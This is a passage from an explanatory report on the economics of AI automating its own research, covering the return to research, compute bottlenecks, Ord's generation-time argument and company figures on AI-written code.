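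The distinction between narrow and broad capability is less clear in practice. Cunningham and colleagues call it a strong simplification and expect some narrow progress to carry over to other tasks. For example, an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would improve the efficiency Chollet wants to measure, and it could quickly make AI better at many other jobs.

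Their own calculations use the ECI to measure capability, so they have to assume that it tracks the ability to do AI research. But the index combines many kinds of test, and a model could gain points on some of them without getting better at AI research.

### Which disputes depend on the axis

The argument over whether AI progress is linear or exponential is largely about which scale to plot it on, as it is in chess. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 ECI points. That gain looks small when plotted against the number of chips, but larger if 15 points multiply the length of task a model can finish. The amount of compute needed to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's doesn't depend on the scale.

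Some disputes involve both the choice of scale and the data. Ge and colleagues found a bend in METR's data partly because of the scale on which they measured errors, but the ceiling of their single S-curve was too low on any scale, because newer models exceeded it.

A sharp break in a trend also remains after any smooth change of scale, but a gradual bend might disappear. Both the METR and Epoch series steepened around 2024. This is better evidence of a real change if the steepening was abrupt, but there are too few models to be sure that it was.

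Whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate is also a factual question, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises e^ECI by about 6.5%. If they had used e^(ECI/10) instead, the figure would be 0.65%, but each 1% rise in capability would then contribute ten times as much to research. The two changes cancel, so the strength of the feedback stays the same.

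Comparing dates instead of heights on a graph is the way to describe acceleration that depends least on the choice of scale. Chan and colleagues do this by defining an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the systems that people alone would have built in ten years arrive in one, however anyone scores them. This comparison requires estimating how quickly people would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. There may also be no single speedup, since AI could make progress in programming ten times as fast but hardly speed up progress in work that is harder to check.

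## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Every improvement in AI software has two opposite effects on later research. It makes artificial researchers cheaper or better, so companies can use more of them. It also leaves one fewer discovery to make, and the remaining ones are usually harder. Economists have studied the balance between these effects for decades, using data on human researchers.

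### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.62 times as fast (2^0.7).

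The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Each doubling of A therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β, which is 1.41 if β is 0.5 and 1.87 if β is 0.9. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero.

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined that paper's data on the American economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1, assuming no duplicated effort (λ = 1). At that value, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the one before.

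### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the number of artificial researchers is proportional to compute C multiplied by efficiency A. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this is the basic growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1.

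The table uses λ = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient in both columns. If the pattern in the left column continued, efficiency would become infinite after 3.9 years, while in the right column it would always remain finite.

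The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ. With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87. Chan and colleagues use the same equation in the calculation described earlier, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Both r and p are then about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set r at 0.7, ignore duplicated effort, and assume that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

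The equation treats doubling the efficiency of software as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, regardless of the quality of their ideas. It ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. It also assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, which, as Ord shows, makes singular growth look easier to reach than it is.

### Estimating the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. For the American economy, the estimate is 1.41/5.15, or 0.27, which is close to the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' β.

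The same data are little help in estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that research input and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data are about as useful as three for telling the two exponents apart. They could not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. They don't conclude that research is useless, and a likelier explanation is that the measure of research input was wrong. If so, the estimate of r is doubtful too.

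Choosing that measure is hard in any field. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year, the smaller group by 60% and the larger one by 20%. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the group gives an r of 0.67 for the smaller group and 2 for the larger one, so whether r is above or below 1 depends on which group is counted.

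Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have continually improved. They converted its rating gains from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency gains, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling. Their central estimate of r is 0.83. In such a short record, a single change can greatly affect the estimate, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

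Eth and Davidson relied more on image recognition, where Epoch found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated r in that field at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation.

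Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgment. They thought that improvements made after a model's main training might up to double r, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. Their best guess was then 1 to 4. But growing compute may explain some of the progress, as with the estimates that Chan and colleagues used, so Eth and Davidson reduced the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

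The reduced range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and the adjustments behind it are as large as the differences between fields. Most of the data also concern the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the number of artificial researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running them, which may fall at a different rate.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used running costs where he could. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he divided efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year, both on a logarithmic scale, to get an r of 1.07. He compared this with earlier estimates, including those by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025).

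| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. These estimates are not independent, since several use the same image recognition records and the same kind of staff counts. An error in accounting for growing compute would therefore shift most of them in the same direction.

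That error could be large. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth, which counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs, is 0.09. Using only the fourth estimate would make r about 0.1.

### How fast and how far

An r above 1 can't last forever, because there must be some limit to how efficient software can get on fixed hardware. Forethought points out that r has to reach zero at that limit, and acceleration ends earlier, when r drops below 1. If r starts at 1.2 and loses 0.02 with each doubling, acceleration stops after ten doublings, with software about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. If it loses 0.1 with each doubling, acceleration stops after two.

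Davidson and Houlden simulated this in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They varied r, the initial speed-up from automating research, and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at recent rates, including the contribution of extra compute.

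Those percentages depend on the authors' ranges for quantities that nobody has measured. But they make an intermediate outcome look plausible, in which research speeds up dramatically for a while and then slows as improvements run short.

### When people still do some of the work

All these calculations assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. Tadepalli drops that assumption. In his model, people are always needed for some tasks, though for a shrinking share, and acceleration lasts only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and keeps taking over new ones quickly enough.

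Neither improving efficiency nor learning new tasks is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow down the rest. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more kinds of work, and its artificial workforce doesn't grow.

The efficiency condition is that r exceeds 1, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 barely meets it. For the automation condition, he combined the growth of METR's time horizons with the range of task lengths in METR's tests. He calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so automation is probably fast enough to meet the condition.

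That figure assumes that tasks in AI research resemble METR's tests. Naam's evidence that horizons grew much more slowly on OpenAI's real research than on tests is a reason to doubt that assumption. If horizons on real research are growing less than about 0.3 times as fast as those on tests, the return falls below 1.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them met both conditions. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mainly on how quickly efficiency is rising. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

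### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from what companies could observe now. They multiply three elasticities:

strength of the loop = r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency)

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without more staff or chips. The paper sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each grown about threefold a year. It uses 6.5, the figure given earlier for e^ECI, for the capability gained from efficiency. For progress to accelerate, the remaining elasticity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

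Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 × ln 2). The next doubling needs twice the research effort, so those 4.5 points have to double research productivity to keep the process going at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI has contributed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later claimed that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09.

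If each point raises research productivity by 9%, doubling efficiency raises it by only about 48%. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, and AI speeds up research without producing a self-sustaining acceleration.

The comparison is rough, and changing one input can reverse it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the top of the range given earlier, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the bottom of the range, the threshold rises to about 42%.

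The fourfold claim probably makes the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues call the figure very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, while AI research also uses a great deal of compute. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort depends on labour in the same proportion, making staff four times as productive multiplies that effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

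They also suggest estimating the missing elasticity from spending. By their figures, companies would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent rate would be about 13% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the rate to keep rising, because better models can do more of the work. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could do almost nothing useful for them.

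### Naam's larger gap

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.8 times stronger on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Much of the difference could come from how one treats the fourfold productivity claim. Cunningham and colleagues accept it for the sake of argument, to show that even a generous figure falls short, so their gap is close to a minimum. If labour is a third of research input, the loop has to be 5.3 times stronger. If AI also makes staff only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey, the gap grows to nearly 11 times. These two changes produce almost exactly Naam's range.

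His reading of the evidence supports the same conclusion. He notes that, without human help, OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He still expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns. He doubts this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

A gap of 5 to 10 times could close quickly or slowly, depending on how fast the contribution of each ECI point rises. If that contribution doubled every year, a fivefold gap would close in 2.3 years and a tenfold gap in 3.3. Nobody has measured it for long enough to show how fast it is rising.

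### Loops that strengthen one another

AI can improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model a network of technologies in which progress in each can speed up the others.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, and a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Progress in either technology alone would slow down, since 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, research on each goes 1.1% faster, so progress in both accelerates. With more than two technologies, progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these effects, a single number for their combined strength, is above 1.

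Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to add the loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. That loop could cause acceleration even without any improvement in algorithms. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the revenue loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1.

It is unknown whether the feedback loops through economic output and revenue make the next improvement easier, because there is little evidence of how much extra output or revenue a given gain in capability brings. Like the chip-production loop, they are also slower than the software loop. An acceleration that depended on them would look less like the sudden explosion in Yudkowsky's scenario and more like the economy-wide growth Hanson expects.

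### Temporary growth spurts

A loop with a strength above 1 may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others, which is likely to cause "growth spurts" in AI progress.

Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute needed to 55%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98 times, and even an infinite improvement could only double overall efficiency. Progress will then stall unless AI begins to improve the other process too.

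Some improvements also have low limits. If the programs that run calculations on a chip use 50% of its capacity, research can at most double their efficiency. AI is likely to help most with this kind of work, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. Testing a new design for the whole model takes longer and costs more.

A company could therefore measure a loop strength above 1 for several months while its AI worked through the improvements that are easiest to check. To tell whether the acceleration was likely to last, the company would need to know which parts of its research the AI was speeding up and how much each part could still improve.

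## How far computing power and waiting time limit acceleration

An AI system might propose a thousand new language model designs in an afternoon, but its developers won't know which ones work until they train and test some models, which takes chips and time. If a company has a fixed number of chips, adding artificial researchers may only lengthen the queue to use those chips.

Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments and compute for training among the bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback from better AI to better research. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out both, so his result that 49% of plausible inputs allow lasting acceleration applies only if neither runs short.

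### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the usual formula, research effort F depends on compute K and labour L:

F = [s × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant s is the weight of compute, and when σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes F = K^s × L^(1−s). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases and compute doesn't, with equal weights:

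| Research labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch argued that there is a bottleneck, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories. If the same figure applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant artificial researchers would make the research only five or six times as fast.

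Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when better software alone could cause an explosion, assuming that AI can do everything a researcher does. If σ is above 1, the return to research r must exceed 1, as in the previous section's calculations. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case people could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

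Even the middle case is demanding. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves labour a weight of one-third. For OpenAI since late 2022, it puts growth at 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff, on a logarithmic scale. The weighted average, 1.15 a year, is the growth in research input. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by this gives an r of about 0.96, and multiplying by labour's weight reduces it to 0.32. The same correction brings all the paper's central estimates of r below 1.

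### What four companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per employee should double when σ is 1, rise about sixfold when σ is 2.58, and stay the same when σ is 0.

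Compute became much cheaper over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. These changes gave an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of "near-frontier" experiments, meaning the number of training runs the size of its main models that a company could do with its research compute. Because models grew so quickly, each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The companies kept paying for them, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without adding experiments.

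Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but σ went from above 1 to below it, though the margin of error includes 1.

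One reason to take the pessimistic version more seriously is that allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson answered an earlier form of the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that economists estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Their estimates also ignore workers who get smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times as fast.

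Davidson also notes that estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Artificial researchers might do this in days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early. He thinks a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible and σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. On that view, compute would not block an explosion in its early stages but might do so later. The table suggests that the difference between these two values of σ appears fairly early, since research with 1,000 times the labour already goes three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

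His most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

This reply fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms improve the frontier model as well. A company that uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model can't run more experiments at that model's level than before. Davidson doubts that research needs such large experiments. For ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.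 This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers grew over the same years.

Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach us more than further modelling. Such experiments could compare what researchers discover when given randomly chosen compute budgets, or test how reliably methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

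### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Removing most of them less than doubled the compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

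They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that total when measured logarithmically.

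A new method's efficiency advantage over an old one can grow with compute, without any new ideas. Suppose the new method is ten times as efficient at today's scale, and its advantage grows 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. After three such increases, it is about 34 times as efficient. Anyone comparing the latest models with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress, even though researchers had made no further discoveries.

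Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example from real designs, a series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each fragment of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold. This is a specific reason to suspect that growing compute has inflated the estimates of r.

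If compute stopped growing, existing methods would stop gaining this extra advantage. Researchers could still discover new methods, and one as important as the Transformer would help immediately at today's scale. But they might find it harder to recognise such a method, because one that is excellent at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. This is a problem for Davidson's hope that researchers can rely on small experiments.

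The 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is about 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale, the same as the lowest efficiency estimate Tadepalli considered. This rate is probably too low as a forecast for fixed compute, because it excludes any gain from the invention of the Transformer. The other figures are also uncertain. The largest Transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, their extrapolation is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, and they did not study reasoning models.

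Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited chips. Despite American export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this 671-billion-parameter model in 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. But DeepSeek could build on ideas that companies with more chips had already tested, which nobody could do if the whole world's compute stopped growing.

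### Generation time

Even a company with unlimited chips has to finish improving a model before that model can help improve the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and argues that singular growth depends mainly on whether that time shrinks.

The basic growth equation has no generation time, because each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of 1, capability becomes infinite at t = 1. If instead each loop lasts one unit of time and adds A² to capability A only when it ends, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million at t = 5. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it cannot produce a singularity, because only finitely many fixed-length loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large.

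So a singularity requires the loops to get shorter. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of successive loops and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ are their gains, Ord's Singularity Theorem states that growth is singular exactly when both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the loop times add up without limit, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never rises above its starting level plus that sum. If the loop times have a finite sum but the gains add up without limit, infinitely many loops finish by a finite date, and capability passes every level by then.

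A singularity requires that the loops take a finite total time and that their gains add up without limit, and exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 months and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total is about 100 months, and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to produce a singularity. But after a million of those loops, about 13 months have passed and capability has risen by only about 14 units, although each loop now takes about two seconds. The theorem is about whether growth is singular, which may have little to do with how fast capability grows at any level people could reach.

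Ord warns against using doubling times to detect a singularity. If capability squares every six months, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, its average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but each generation still takes six months, so capability is finite at every date. Solomonoff's doublings do lead to a singularity, because faster computers shorten each generation.

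Now suppose that the first loop takes six months, each later loop takes 10% less time than the one before, and each multiplies capability by 1.2. The loop times add up to 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so infinitely many loops would fit into five years. If no loop can take less than a month, the result is quite different:

| Loops completed | Months elapsed | Length of next loop | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
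| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.5 months | 2.5 |
| 10 | 39 | 2.1 months | 6.2 |
| 17 | 50 | 1 month | 22 |
| 27 | 60 | 1 month | 137 |

The loops reach their minimum length after about 17 rounds and 50 months. From then on growth is exponential, because capability increases by the same factor each month. It grows about ninefold a year, compared with 44% a year at the start. If each loop added a fixed amount of capability instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor, growth after month 50 would be linear.

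### What keeps loops from shrinking

In Ord's examples, a loop can take seconds (redesigning the software around a model), months (improving the model's initial training) or decades (replacing the lithography that prints the most advanced chips). The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also make progress.

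Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson asks whether this would stop progress from accelerating. By his median estimate, software has to double in efficiency five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole development cycle to take half as long, training time must halve too. A company can do this by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the pace doubles after two.

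One premise of the argument is that training runs can keep getting shorter. If training time halves with every six doublings of software efficiency, cutting a run from 100 days to one day would take about 40 doublings, or a trillion-fold gain. Software would probably reach its limits long before that, unless the company used more of its gains to shorten training and fewer to make models more capable.

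Davidson also modelled what would happen if full automation began while training still took a long time. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in his equations, starting with software that doubles in efficiency roughly every month:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
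| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining matters more when automation arrives suddenly, because the company has had no chance to shorten its training runs beforehand. If automation arrives gradually, runs will probably be shorter by the time it is complete. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs have become shorter by then, or AI can improve a lot without retraining, such as through better tools or ways of running the same model with less computing power.

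Chips and electricity affect the loop because they determine how long a training run of a given size takes. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and companies have kept runs to a few months mainly by using more and better chips. If a company's chips and power supply stopped growing, a run with five times as much compute would take 15 months instead of three. To avoid the delay, the company would have to get the whole fivefold gain from algorithms.

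### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and he describes the course an intelligence explosion might then take:

- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at the pace they set.
- **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the percentage growth rate rises.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** The loops can't get any shorter, and capability grows at a high but steady rate.
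- **Levelling off.** Further improvements run out and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

In the six-month example, growth accelerates for 50 months and then continues at ninefold a year. A singular curve fitted to those 50 months might describe them very well but still give a completely wrong forecast for month 60.

The third phase depends on each loop multiplying capability by about the same factor. If ideas get harder to find while the loops stay the same length, each loop will bring a smaller percentage gain, and growth may start to slow as soon as acceleration ends. Ord allows for such variations. He also points out that the curve could flatten well below the limits of intelligence, because current types of chip or neural network might reach their limits first or training data in some fields might be too scarce.

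A minimum loop time rules out singular growth, but it doesn't rule out a decade of progress in a year, which would take only a constant tenfold speed-up. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

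## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies rarely publish how long their development loops take, but they do publish other figures on how much AI helps with their research, such as how much code it writes and how fast new models improve. Most of these figures are the companies' own measurements. Code is the easiest thing to count, but the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.

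### Code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merged into its shared software in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of speed. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20, while Claude writes the other 80, still produces 100 lines. The eightfold rise is a better measure because it compares output, but it counts long-winded or unimportant code as much as any other. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

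METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code, assuming each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

In one common type of model, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, which gives the two equal weight. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half the researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. With fixed proportions, code could rise eightfold only if much of the extra went into things that matter less. A reader of Kwa's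 argument on LessWrong described something like this, saying that AI lets their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to therandomarchivist, in *2027*, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks, and about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform.

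These figures cover more of a researcher's job than a count of code does. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figures are shares of tasks, which don't directly measure progress. If Claude completely freed people from 26% of their work and changed nothing else, they could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people still have to supervise it.

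### What staff report

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. Anthropic has published its researchers' estimates in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Fewer than 20 people took part in the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 answered a Slack poll for Claude Mythos.

METR (2026) ran a larger survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

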